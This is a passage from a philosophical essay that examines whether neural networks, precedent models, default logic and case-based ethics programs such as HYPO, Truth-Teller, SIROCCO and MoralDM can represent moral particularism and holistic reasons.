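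Guarini distinguishes implicit standards, which exist only in the strengths of a network's connections, from explicit ones that a person can state and argue about. He imagines a second process that takes the MCC's hidden values as its input and puts some of the implicit standards into words. It might do so badly, which would explain why people are surprised by their own reactions to the violinist. The idea is plausible, but he has not built this process, and it would do the comparing and revising needed for reclassification, which he found hard to explain without principles in his 2006 paper.

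### Whether networks favour particularism

The philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Rules*, is much more sympathetic to particularism. He thinks brains work like very large neural networks and moral knowledge consists in the strengths of the connections between neurons. People understand a new situation by fitting it to a prototype, a typical kind of situation learned from experience. A child who sees Johnny taking a banana from Michael's lunch bag recognises a theft at once and has some idea what to do about it. She may be wrong, since Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier.

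Churchland supports this with examples of people who behave well without consulting rules. A stroke destroyed his relative Aunt Betty's capacity for language, so she could no longer understand or state a rule, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly. A congressman who wanted courts to display the Ten Commandments could name only three of them on television, but Churchland presumes he was a decent man. Basketball players could not recall the right rule out of 10,000 in time to make a pass.

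The examples are convincing evidence against the idea that people usually act well by recalling sentences. They are not evidence against implicit standards of Guarini's kind, which a person could have without being able to state them. Aunt Betty had learned right from wrong before her stroke, so her case shows that moral skill can survive the loss of language, but it doesn't show that she could have acquired that skill without language.

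Churchland also explains the abortion debate differently. He says that both sides cite rules but really disagree about whether an early fetus is more like a "mindless clutch of cells" or an "innocent and defenseless person". The MCC has no way to represent this disagreement. In Guarini's example the fetus is "Jack", with the same code as any other Jack, so the network treats it as a person from the start. That suits Thomson's argument, which grants that the fetus is a person, but it leaves out the question Churchland thinks matters most.

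Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated an appeal to prototypes. They reply that if an act is wrong when it shares enough of the central features of wrong acts, then wrong acts do have something in common, because each has at least one of these features. Tsu, who defends particularism, objects that a prototype is a set of features that only the most typical members of a category have together, not a list from which every member has at least one. Tsu adds that a list joined by "or" can't explain why some wrong acts are more typical than others.

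These objections work against a simple list, but a pattern can be more complicated than a list. Suppose an act is wrong if it has at least three of five features. This rule is finite, and it allows for degrees, since an act with all five is more typical than an act with three. The MCC's calculation is more complicated but also finite. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore right that learning from prototypes doesn't eliminate patterns. But the pattern may be too long for anyone to use in reasoning, and a generalist like Guarini's defender of standards would need one that people can use.

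Andy Clark, a philosopher who works on cognitive science, takes a position between Churchland and the generalists. According to Tsu, Clark agreed in 1996 that the brain works like a network and that morality is shapeless, but he denied that this makes moral rules unimportant. The rules he has in mind summarise past judgements and mainly help people solve moral problems together. In his example, Muslim parents want a school to excuse their daughter from activities that involve physical closeness to boys, and the head teacher would rather let the girl decide. Clark thinks each side has to begin by stating the principles behind its view.

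Tsu answers that the parents could explain themselves with a parable from scripture, or by describing what is special about their situation. He accepts that summary rules are useful, especially in emergencies when there is no time to think, but he denies that they govern how people see what matters in a case. He is probably right that the discussion could begin with a story. But the head teacher also has to plan next year's swimming lessons, dances and school trips, and a rough statement of what the parents object to would be more useful for that than another parable.

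## Formal models of what a stored case can represent

Even a small network like Guarini's involves too much arithmetic to follow by hand. An invented example with three yes/no features is short enough to check completely, and some common ways of using stored cases fail even on that.

### A lie, a bluff and marked cards

The features are whether an act takes place in a card game that permits bluffing (*K*), whether the person makes a false statement (*L*), and whether she has marked cards in her hand (*X*). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The case base holds four cases, and a program has to judge two more.

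| Case | *K* | *L* | *X* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: lying to a neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Stored: holding marked cards at home | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not wrong |
| Stored: bluffing in a game | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not wrong |
| Stored: holding marked cards in a game | 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| New: lying to a neighbour while holding marked cards | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| New: bluffing in a game with marked cards | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |

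In the new cases, most people would easily see that marked cards don't excuse lying to a neighbour and that being allowed to bluff doesn't make it acceptable to cheat.

The simplest scoring method gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features present, as in the kitchen-scales model that Dancy rejects. Let the weights be *k*, *l* and *x*, and suppose an act is wrong if its total reaches a threshold *t*.

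- The lie is wrong, so *l* ≥ *t*. The bluff is not wrong, so *k* + *l* < *t*. Together these make *k* negative.
- Holding marked cards at home is not wrong, so *x* < *t*. Holding them in a game is wrong, so *k* + *x* ≥ *t*. Together these make *k* positive.

No number is both negative and positive, so no additive score with one threshold fits even the four stored cases.

Multiplying features together solves the problem. One such score is 2*L*(1 − *K*) + 2*XK*, with a threshold of 1. A false statement adds 2 only outside a game, and marked cards add 2 only inside one, so all four wrong acts score 2 and the other two score 0. The game has no weight of its own in this formula and only determines whether the other features count. In Dancy's terms, it disables the false statement and enables the marked cards. The additive score fails because it has to treat the game as a reason for or against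 the act.

In the formula, the weight of a false statement drops to zero in a game, but the verdicts alone don't show that it does. Each set of weights below, with a threshold of 1, gives the right verdict in all six cases. Positive weights count towards an act being wrong.

| What a game does to a false statement | *L* outside | *L* inside | *X* outside | *X* inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it count less | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
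| Drops it to zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverses it | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

With the last set of weights, a false statement makes an act in a game less wrong, perhaps because bluffing makes the game worth playing. An atomist could accept the weights in the first row but not these. A case base of descriptions and verdicts can therefore show that context matters without showing whether any feature has changed its valence.

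More cases might show whether a false statement keeps its weight of 0.5 in a game or drops to zero. Suppose that gloating over a beaten opponent has a weight of 0.7, which is not quite enough to make it wrong. If the false statement keeps its weight, a player who bluffs and gloats acts wrongly, because the total weight is 1.2. If it drops to zero, the total is only 0.7 and she does nothing wrong. But this test assumes that gloating has the same weight whether or not the player is also bluffing, and a holist need not accept that.

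### Retrieving the nearest case

A program can also judge a new case by finding the stored case nearest to it and copying its verdict. A simple measure of distance adds up the weights of the features on which two cases differ.

Telling a lie while holding marked cards differs from the plain lie only in *X*, and from holding marked cards at home only in *L*. The program should retrieve the plain lie, so outside a game, *L* must weigh more than *X* in the distance between cases.

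The bluff with marked cards differs from the plain bluff only in *X*, and from the case of marked cards in a game only in *L*. Here the program should retrieve the case of marked cards in a game, so *L* must weigh less than *X*.

One fixed set of weights cannot satisfy both conditions. If the weights are equal, the program finds two equally near cases with opposite verdicts, and if they are unequal, it gets at least one of the new cases wrong. Letting the three nearest cases vote doesn't help, because it only swaps the two conditions.

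Global weights are the same for every comparison, whereas local weights can depend on the case. Local weights solve the problem here, because *L* could have a weight of 2 and *X* a weight of 1 outside a game, and the reverse inside one. Someone has to know that *K* matters, or the program has to learn it. The program could learn it from these stored cases, because the lie and the bluff differ only in *K* and have opposite verdicts. Such pairs are less likely in a case base with many features.

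Even if the program found that *K* matters, the four stored cases would not determine how. The rule "an act is wrong exactly when *K* and *L* differ" fits all four cases but permits bluffing with marked cards. The rule "an act is wrong exactly when *K* and *X* are the same" also fits them but permits lying to a neighbour while holding marked cards. The stored verdicts don't exclude either rule, and we reject both because we already know something about lying and cheating.

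Another solution is to change the descriptions. If the features are "a false statement outside a game" and "marked cards in a game", each new case has the same description as one of the stored wrong acts. Nearest-case retrieval and an additive score then both work with fixed weights. Generalists similarly say that Dancy's examples leave out part of the reason. Changing the descriptions is a good way to design a record, but the designer has to identify what matters before the program can use the record.

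Finally, the program could store all six cases and look them up. This is practical with three yes/no features, which have only eight combinations, but twenty such features have more than a million. Rote storage also fails when a relevant feature is missing from the record. For example, a stage magician holding marked cards tells the audience that the pack is ordinary. His case matches that of the person who lies to a neighbour while holding marked cards on all three recorded features, but he does nothing wrong because he is performing, which the record has no field for.

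### Precedents that record a reason

Judges usually give a reason for their decision as well as a verdict. Horty, building on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, developed the reason model of precedent, which uses these reasons. The model describes cases by factors, recorded features that each favour one side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent as a set of factors, an outcome and a reason. The reason is a set of factors on the winning side that the judge considered sufficient to support the outcome, given the factors on the other side.

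Suppose Ben promised to fix Ann's bike (*p*₁) and she needs it for an interview (*p*₂), but he is tired (*c*₁). The first two factors favour his fixing it, and the third is against. Someone decides that he ought to fix it and gives the promise as the reason. This decision ranks *p*₁ above *c*₁, and later decisions may not contradict that ranking. If Ben is tired again and has promised again, he ought to fix the bike even if Ann has no interview.

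Suppose that Ben has promised and is tired, and his daughter has also broken her arm (*c*₂). The earlier decision ranked the promise above tiredness, but not above tiredness and a broken arm together, so the new case could be decided either way. If someone decides that Ben need not fix the bike because of the broken arm, that decision ranks *c*₂ above *p*₁ from then on.

Under other models of precedent, the same decision binds a different set of new cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two such models. In the result model, a precedent binds a new case only if the new case has every factor that supported the precedent's outcome and no additional factor against it. In the strict model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies.

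| Model | Promise against tiredness, no interview | Promise against tiredness and a broken arm |
|---|---|---|
| Result model | Open | Open |
| Reason model | Ben ought to fix the bike | Open |
| Strict model | Ben ought to fix the bike | Ben ought to fix the bike |

The strict model turns the decision into a total standard, which is implausible for promises. The result model is more cautious, but it ignores the stated reason. The reason model seems best suited to moral cases, though it depends on accepting the stated reason as the actual ground of the decision. If a later judge could say the ground was really the promise and the interview together, the precedent would have no more force than it has in the result model.

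The ranking in the reason model grows from one decision to the next without anyone writing it down in advance, which a particularist may like. But each factor in the model always favours the same side, much as in Guarini's weak contributory standards. Adding the game to the lie changes the verdict from wrong to not wrong, so *K* would have to favour "not wrong", but adding the game to the marked cards changes it from not wrong to wrong, so *K* would also have to favour "wrong". The four stored card-game cases are therefore inconsistent as precedents, whichever sides *L* and *X* favour. Leaving *K* out doesn't help, because the lie and the bluff would then have the same description and opposite verdicts.

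*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a legal example of inconsistent precedents. A plaintiff won one case, and a defendant won a later case that had fewer factors in the defendant's favour and more in the plaintiff's. The two precedents require opposite decisions in a third case. Such an inconsistency may mean that somebody made a mistake, or that context has changed which side a factor favours. The model can't distinguish these possibilities, so a holist's best examples would look like errors.

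To represent a reversal, someone has to replace the factor with finer ones. If "a false statement outside a game" and "marked cards in a game" are factors favouring "wrong", the four precedents are consistent and imply the verdicts on both new cases.

The factor models also have no separate place for disablers. Suppose someone records the threat by Ann's brother as a factor against fixing the bike, and correctly decides that Ben need not fix it. If Ann also needs the bike for an interview, the model weighs the threat against her need as well as against the promise. But if the threat only stops the promise from counting, it should not be weighed against her need.

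### Precedents about matters of degree

Some later models relax the requirement that a factor is simply present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) separates the decision into two stages, first from facts to factors and then from factors to outcome. The facts can lie on a dimension with many values, such as how well a company protected its information. This dimension may favour either side, with a neutral area between. Adam Rigoni proposed that precedents identify the switching points, where a factor starts or stops applying.

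This lets a dimension favour different sides, but it is not yet a reversal in Dancy's sense, because the direction changes with the level of protection itself rather than with something else about the case. Similarly, one price can be too high and another too low, but this doesn't show that the same price can count in different directions.

The paper comes closer to holism when it discusses factors that may not be independent. Two dimensions can together determine whether a factor applies, so whether one fact makes a difference can depend on the other. Each precedent marks out an area where the factor definitely applies or definitely does not, and people can argue about the cases between these areas. But the paper puts the interaction between the dimensions in the first stage, so that the factors can remain independent in the second. This systematically makes factors finer, and precedents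 help decide where their boundaries lie.

Such models can be difficult to use. In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken criticises Horty's and Rigoni's models of cases with dimensions and proposes an alternative that can represent less but is arguably easier to apply. He also examines the difference between a factor that is absent and one that a record explicitly denies. Vorobej's correction to Dancy relied on the same difference.

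### General rules with exceptions

Horty's work on default logic represents disablers as a distinct element. A default is a rule, such as "birds fly", that supports a conclusion unless something prevents it. According to the review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Raymond Reiter's original version adds default rules to ordinary logic, then identifies sets of conclusions that use as many of these rules as possible without contradiction.

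*Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2007) uses such rules to analyze reasons. A fact is a reason for a conclusion when it triggers a default that supports the conclusion and that default is not excluded. Defaults can have priorities, which determine what to conclude when they conflict. Further defaults can set these priorities or exclude a default altogether. This captures the difference between Ben's two excuses. The default about his daughter's broken arm has priority over the default about promises, whereas the threat excludes the default about promises.

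Three defaults are enough for the card game:

1. If an act involves a false statement, it is wrong.
2. If an act takes place in a game that permits bluffing, exclude the default about false statements.
3. If someone has marked cards in such a game, what she does is wrong.

If we also treat an act as not wrong when no default supports the conclusion that it is wrong, these rules give the right verdict in all six cases. The false statement is a reason against the lie but not against the bluff, even though the rules are the same in every case. Horty uses his account to examine Dancy's argument from holism to an extreme form of particularism. McKeever and Ridge reject the same inference in *Turning on Default Reasons*.

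Defaults can also produce something like a reversal. Dancy's example is a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Modelling it takes three defaults. The first goes from looking red to being red, the second excludes the first for anyone who has taken the drug, and the third goes from looking red after taking the drug to being blue. No default changes which conclusion it supports. The premise of the third default includes both looking red and having taken the drug, and the logic does not determine whether the drug is part of the reason or only an enabler.

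The three rules for the card game are short and each is useful in practice, which is an advantage over a principle with an unspecified "other things equal" clause. But the example has only one excluder, and real promises and lies have many. We need another default for the stage magician, one that excludes the default about false statements when the audience has come to be fooled. Default logic makes it easy to add exceptions without rewriting the original rule, but it provides no way to tell when the list of exceptions is complete.

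Horty's 2012 book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, extends the account to intensifiers and attenuators, returns to Dancy's example of the borrowed book, and discusses whether a weaker default can exclude a stronger one. Nair and Horty's *The Logic of Reasons* (2016) describes other problems that earlier work had left unsolved or covered inadequately, including how reasons combine. If a promise has priority over tiredness and over a dislike of bicycle repairs, it does not follow that it has priority over both together. In the reason model, the promise has priority over the pair only if a precedent has established that ranking. This problem is a small instance of Berker's question about how particularists can know how reasons combine.

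The two parts of Horty's work partly fit together. We can read a precedent as a default from its reason to its outcome, with priority over defaults for the other side, so cases can supply both rules and rankings. But we cannot learn from such a ranking that a game disables the objection to false statements. We have to work that out from the cases or know it already.

### Relevance and weighing

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, separate two questions that a moral theory has to answer: which properties matter in a given context, and how they matter. A relevance function answers the first by listing the relevant properties for each context. A weighing relation answers the second by saying which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let *N*(*a*, *C*) be the set of relevant properties that option *a* has in context *C*, and let ⊵ mean "at least weakly outweighs".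 Then *a* is permissible in *C* if

*N*(*a*, *C*) ⊵ *N*(*b*, *C*) for every available option *b*.

They had already used a similar framework to explain how people choose, in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016).

One of their examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is impolite to take the biggest piece of cake, so you may take a medium piece when there is also a big one and a small one, but not when only the medium and small pieces are left. No ranking of the pieces gives both verdicts, because the first requires medium and small to be equal and the second requires small to be better. But the property "polite" explains both, because it is relational, meaning that whether an option has it depends on the context as well as the option.

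Context can enter the framework in at least three places, and the card game illustrates all of them. Suppose the person could always have kept quiet and left the marked cards in a drawer. An act is wrong if its relevant properties fail to match those of this harmless alternative.

| Where context enters | Properties that matter | How they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Outside a game, only false statements; inside, only marked cards | Each counts against an act |
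| Description | Always "false statement outside a game" and "marked cards in a game" | Each counts against an act |
| Weighing | Always false statements, marked cards and being in a game | False statements count against an act only without the game, marked cards only with it |

The verdicts are the same on all three versions. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of a moral theory by its deontic content, that is, by its verdicts about what is permissible. They compare it to science, where different theories can fit the same observations. They also show that any theory in their framework has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts but has the same relevant properties in every context. Some of these properties usually have to be relational, as in the second row of the table.

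This result means that a case base may not show whether holism is true, because even a complete and perfectly reliable set of verdicts could fit both a holistic and an atomistic theory. Dietrich and List think that people who care about moral reasons should still care which theory is right, because the theories give different explanations. They add that the distinction between atomism and holism makes sense only once we settle what counts as a single property. "A false statement outside a game" may be one property or two, so the old dispute about whether anyone has stated the full reason comes back.

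Their definition of atomism is stricter than the usual one. They call a theory atomistic if its weighing relation is separable. This means that for any sets of properties *S* and *S*′, and any set *T* that overlaps with neither,

*S* ⊵ *S*′ if and only if *S* ∪ *T* ⊵ *S*′ ∪ *T*,

provided that the theory can compare the sets. In other words, adding the same properties to both sides never changes which side wins. Fixed numerical weights that add up are a special case. A theory that is not separable is holistic, and Dietrich and List put Dancy's view in this group.

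Separability also fails when context changes only the strength of a reason. In the first set of weights for the card game, a false statement has more weight than marked cards when no game is being played, and less weight during a game. This makes the weighing non-separable, although both features always count against an act. Someone who accepts Guarini's weak contributory standards could therefore be a holist by this definition without thinking that any feature changes valence. Dietrich and List introduce the distinction in terms of valence, but their formal condition is about the kitchen-scales model as a whole.

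Their separation of relevance from weighing is more helpful. A relevance function can represent a drop to zero by removing Ben's promise from the list when Ann's brother threatens him. It cannot by itself make Little Joe's fun count against squishing worms, because the weighing relation does not change with the context. Representing a reversal requires non-separable weighing or a finer property, such as "cruel fun". The model therefore treats the two kinds of variation differently, even though we may not be able to tell from a set of verdicts which one has occurred.

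Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property relevant. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee is in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model on which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Schwarz was writing about preferences, but a moral case base has the same difficulty. If all the liars in the records, and only the liars, happened to wear red shoelaces, the verdicts would fit a rule about shoelaces as well as they fit a rule about lying.

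He also points out that the model leaves out an ordinary kind of reason. The fact that it is raining is a reason to carry an umbrella, but you care about staying dry, not about the rain itself. The rain explains how the umbrella helps. Ben's promise is similar in that he made it on Thursday and nothing he does on Saturday will change that. In Dietrich and List's model, his options differ in whether he keeps the promise, not in whether he made it. This is a reasonable way to represent his choice, but particularists and their opponents usually argue about the promise itself, so we have to translate their claims before the model can represent them.

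### Context and confidence in moral theories

Szabo and Modgil (2025) give context a different role in their model of moral uncertainty. In *Accounting for Context*, they argue that credences, numbers that represent how much confidence a person or group has in different moral theories, should depend on the situation. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

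A simple rule tells FROBO to help the person in immediate danger. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but it relies on a prediction about the blockade that FROBO has too little time and computing power to make well. Szabo and Modgil reduce the credence in utilitarianism for this action as follows:

1. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, the theory that follows the rule.
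2. Each contextual feature assigns a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1 to each theory for each action. For the left room, FROBO's limited resources give utilitarianism 0.1 and deontology 1.
3. Multiplying gives 0.06 and 0.4.
4. Rescaling these so that they add up to 1 gives about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology.

The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because neither theory needs a difficult prediction there. A second version of the method takes the smallest number instead of multiplying, which gives credences of 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room. FROBO then scores each action by adding up the theories' evaluations, weighted by the credences for that action. If utilitarianism gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology gives them 0 and 3, the second version gives scores of 0.2 and 1.2. FROBO therefore goes to the patient, as it would have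 with the original credences, which give scores of 0.6 and 1.2.

Context does change the decision in another of their examples. Both theories in it are utilitarian, but under one of them, two-level utilitarianism, an agent follows established rules where they exist and calculates only where they don't. The agent has a rule about saving the patient but has to calculate the value of saving the insulin.

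| | Left room, with insulin | Right room, with patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (credence 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism (credence 0.4) | 4 | 3 |
| Score with the original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Score with the adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but FROBO chooses the right one. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which the overall ranking should place one action above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a broad class of methods. They compare these violations to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in every group disappears or reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

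I don't think the comparison justifies the decision, though it explains the arithmetic. Poor computing power makes both theories' evaluations of the left room unreliable, so each gets a factor of 0.1. Rescaling the credences cancels these factors, so the left room keeps its score of 2.2, as if both evaluations were reliable. The right room's score rises because act utilitarianism, which gave it 0, loses most of its influence there. I find it hard to see why this is a reason to save the patient. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people do or should adjust their credences this way.

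The model does not permit reversal in the particularist's sense. A theory's evaluation of an action stays fixed, and context changes only how much weight it gets. Because the contextual numbers are always greater than zero, a theory's contribution can't change direction or disappear. Szabo and Modgil exclude zero so that no contextual feature can entirely invalidate a theory. The overall ranking of two actions can still reverse, as it does for FROBO, but this changes the verdict, not the valence of a reason.

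The same arithmetic works for the card game if we treat an objection to false statements and an objection to marked cards as two small theories. Each starts with a credence of 0.5 and gives a score of 1 to any act it applies to. We multiply the credence in the objection to marked cards by 0.25 outside a game, and the credence in the objection to false statements by 0.25 inside one. After rescaling, the reduced credence is 0.2 and the other is 0.8. If an act is wrong when its score is above 0.5, the lie is wrong with a score of 0.8, the bluff is not wrong with a score of 0.2, and the other four verdicts are also right. The objection to false statements still has some weight inside the game, but not enough to make the bluff wrong.

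## Case-based ethics systems that have been built

The card game needs only three features, which any card player could list, but lawyers, doctors and engineers have no such list for their own cases. The researchers who built case-based programs for these fields had to decide what to record about each case and how to compare the records. Those decisions largely determined which kinds of moral variation the programs could represent.

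### HYPO and CATO

Case-based reasoning in AI grew partly out of research on law, according to Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006, *Case-based reasoning and law*). One of the earliest programs was HYPO, which generates arguments about trade secret disputes, such as a company accusing a rival of taking its recipe. Ashley and Rissland (1987, *Compare and Contrast*) built it for fields without strong causal theories or well-understood regularities, where people argue from earlier cases because they can't calculate the right answer.

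Ashley and Rissland chose dimensions for describing cases. A dimension is a kind of fact that can strengthen or weaken one side's claim, such as how widely a company had already disclosed its secret. HYPO compares stored cases with a new one by the dimensions they share. Suppose a bakery sues a former baker over a recipe. He had signed a secrecy agreement and the bakery kept the recipe in a safe, but it had also shown the recipe to a supplier. The case base holds three earlier disputes.

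| Earlier dispute | What it shares with the bakery's case | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | Secrecy agreement | The company |
| Glue | Secrecy agreement, locked storage | The company |
| Perfume | Disclosure to a supplier | The former employee |

The glue case is more relevant than the paint case, because it shares everything the paint case shares with the current case, and more. HYPO doesn't rank the glue case against the perfume case, since neither shares everything the other does. Ashley and Rissland call this arrangement a claim lattice. The bakery's lawyer can use it to find the glue case to cite, and the baker's lawyer can use it to find the perfume case.

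Ashley and Rissland could have ranked the glue and perfume cases by giving each dimension a numerical weight, but they refused to fix such weights because a factor's importance depends on the case. A secrecy agreement may matter a great deal while the recipe is secret, but very little once a newspaper has printed it. HYPO therefore uses earlier cases to work out how much a fact should count. Their reasoning is close to Dancy's objection to the kitchen-scales model, though they arrived at it from how lawyers argue in practice.

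CATO, a later program by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, describes cases by factors. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues explain this in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, which turns CATO's style of argument into formal rules. As in the reason model of precedent, each factor always favours the same side. CATO also groups factors under more general headings, which a lawyer can use to play down a difference between two cases. If the glue company had a safe and another company did not, the other company's lawyer can reply that a signed agreement also protects a secret.

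Both programs can represent a factor that matters more in one case than in another, because neither assigns weights to factors. CATO cannot represent a reversal, for the same reason that the four card-game cases were inconsistent as precedents. A factor can count for nothing in a case only if whoever writes the record leaves it out. Neither program is meant to give a final verdict, so asking whether a lawyer would be willing to use the arguments is a better test than counting right and wrong answers.

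### Comparing two people who might keep quiet

Bruce McLaren and Ashley applied this style of comparison to ethics. Their program, described in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995), takes two dilemmas about telling the truth and writes a few paragraphs comparing them. In one dilemma, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a little league coach, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over age, and must decide whether to ignore it.

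Each case record lists the people involved, their relationships, the actions open to the person who might tell the truth, and the reasons for each action. The relationships come from a list of about 80, including family, commercial and professional ones. The reasons come from a hierarchy based on the work of the philosopher Sissela Bok, whose top-level headings are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Labels on each reason record how critical it is, whether it is altruistic and whether a moral principle supports it.

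Truth-Teller works in four phases:

1. It aligns the two cases by matching similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the players on other teams have a claim to a game played by the rules. The program matches these under "fairness".
2. It qualifies the reasons, making some stronger or weaker in the light of people's roles and what is at stake.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that would make a convincing argument. It may also conclude that the cases are only weakly comparable, or not comparable at all.
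4. It turns the result into prose.

The program's output for Victor and Terry includes arguments that each has the stronger reason to tell the truth. Fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case, because a client places more trust in a lawyer than opposing teams place in a coach. But Terry would set an example of honesty for children, and he would probably gain little by keeping quiet. His reasons for telling the truth are all altruistic, whereas Victor might do so partly to win his client's goodwill.

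This is a good model of intensifiers and attenuators. Trust makes the client's right to know count for more, without itself being a reason for Victor to speak up. Truth-Teller represents disabling and reversal less well. If some circumstance meant that the client had no right to know, whoever wrote the record would leave that reason out, so the disabling would happen before the program started. Honesty may bring Victor goodwill and silence may bring him a fee, so his own advantage appears on both sides, but these are different advantages and neither has reversed.

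Five professional ethicists scored Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. Expert opinion is a reasonable test for a program that gives no verdict, but it can't separate the program's contribution from that of the people who wrote the case records. Perhaps the most perceptive point in the comparison is that Terry has children watching him, but the people who wrote the record had already listed this among his reasons.

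### Principles defined by the cases they applied to

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, deals with engineering ethics, which has both a written code and a long record of decisions about it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954. Its seven licensed members give opinions on how the society's code applies to particular situations, and the board has now issued more than 650.

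Professional codes of ethics contain rules such as the one that engineers should put public safety first. McLaren (2003) argues in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such rules precisely enough to deduce a verdict from them. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a rule to particular facts, and over many decisions these links show what the rule means in practice. McLaren calls this an extensional definition, which defines a term by listing what it applies to. An intensional definition would state the conditions for applying it.

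In the board's case 82-5, for example, an engineer at a large defence firm reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected the reports. According to EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, the board ruled that he had no duty to keep pressing the matter or go to the authorities, though he had a right to do so as a matter of conscience. The board noted that the complaint was about wasted public money and that nobody's health or safety was in danger.

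Now imagine a new case, in which an engineer called Dana reports weak welds on a footbridge and her employer tells her to drop the matter. SIROCCO's method would go roughly as follows:

1. Someone describes Dana's situation in the terms the program uses for stored cases.
2. The program finds earlier cases with similar facts. Case 82-5 is a plausible match, because in both an employee reports a problem with the work and the employer rejects the report.
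3. It follows the links from those facts to the parts of the code that the board discussed.
4. It lists the cases and rules that may be relevant to Dana.

The program doesn't judge whether Dana should go to the authorities. A person who reads case 82-5 can see that the absence of danger mattered to the board. The footbridge is dangerous, so the earlier ruling probably doesn't excuse Dana from taking the matter further. The most similar case on the list may be useful mainly because of how it differs from Dana's.

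McLaren tested whether the links between rules and facts helped by comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use them and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. The links helped SIROCCO predict which rules and past cases were relevant. Together with the board's citations of earlier cases, they also helped it do better than the text search. This is better evidence than Truth-Teller's scores, because removing one part of a program shows what that part contributes.

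SIROCCO can represent a rule that matters in one case and not in another, because the record includes decisions of both kinds. It doesn't need to represent a rule that favors an act in one case and counts against it in another, since a code that told engineers to protect the public would hardly count against doing so. A particularist may like that each case adds to a rule's meaning without anyone completing a list of conditions. But the board starts from a written code, and SIROCCO's task is to find the relevant parts of it. The program is evidence that principles can be useful even when nobody can state exactly when they apply.

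### Matching the structure of moral dilemmas

Two cases can also be alike in how their parts are related. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, give a pair of examples from a psychology study by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. In both, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests. In the first, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can throw one person onto the bomb. Most participants accepted the first action and rejected the second, although both sacrifice one person to save nine.

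A list of features such as "bomb", "restaurant" and "one person dies" would make the two cases almost identical. They differ in how the death relates to the rescue. Throwing someone onto the bomb uses that person's death as the means of saving the others, while in the patio case the death is a side effect. The long-standing principle of double effect permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that later experiments have cast doubt on whether the principle explains people's judgements, but they found it the simplest explanation of the judgements they wanted to model.

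Their program extends MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani and others built in 2008. MoralDM stores each case as a set of statements about who does what to whom and what causes what. It compares two cases by looking for matching relations, so a bomb that threatens guests can correspond to a trolley that threatens passengers. The original program compared each new dilemma with every stored case and took the choice that most of them suggested. It also applied rules from psychological research, and it followed the rules whenever the two methods disagreed.

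People can't compare a new situation with everything they remember, so Blass and Forbus used a quicker retrieval method. It first finds up to three stored cases with roughly similar content, then compares their structure with that of the new situation in detail. Its weakness is that cases with very similar content can have opposite right answers, as the patio case and the other bomb case do.

They therefore let the program combine similar cases into generalizations. If it combines a case about a bomb with one about a trolley, the bomb and the trolley become an abstract dangerous object. Each fact receives a probability equal to the proportion of the combined cases that contain it, and in later comparisons the program ignores any fact whose probability is below a cutoff. Facts the cases share therefore matter more, and details such as the restaurant drop out.

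The test used eight dilemmas in four easily confused pairs like the two bomb cases. In each pair, most of Waldmann and Dieterich's participants had accepted one action and rejected the other, and Blass and Forbus counted the majority's answer as correct. For each dilemma, they trained the program on all 127 non-empty selections from the other seven.

With up to four stored cases, the program performed equally well whether it retrieved single cases or generalizations. With five to seven, it did better with generalizations, matching an exhaustive search of all the cases. With seven stored cases and generalizations, it gave the right answer every time, while the original MoralDM had never exceeded 75% on the same dilemmas. The program had to search a second time in 25% of trials with generalizations and 35% with single cases. Adding stored cases with the opposite answer made retrieval of single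 cases slightly less accurate but had no significant effect on generalizations.

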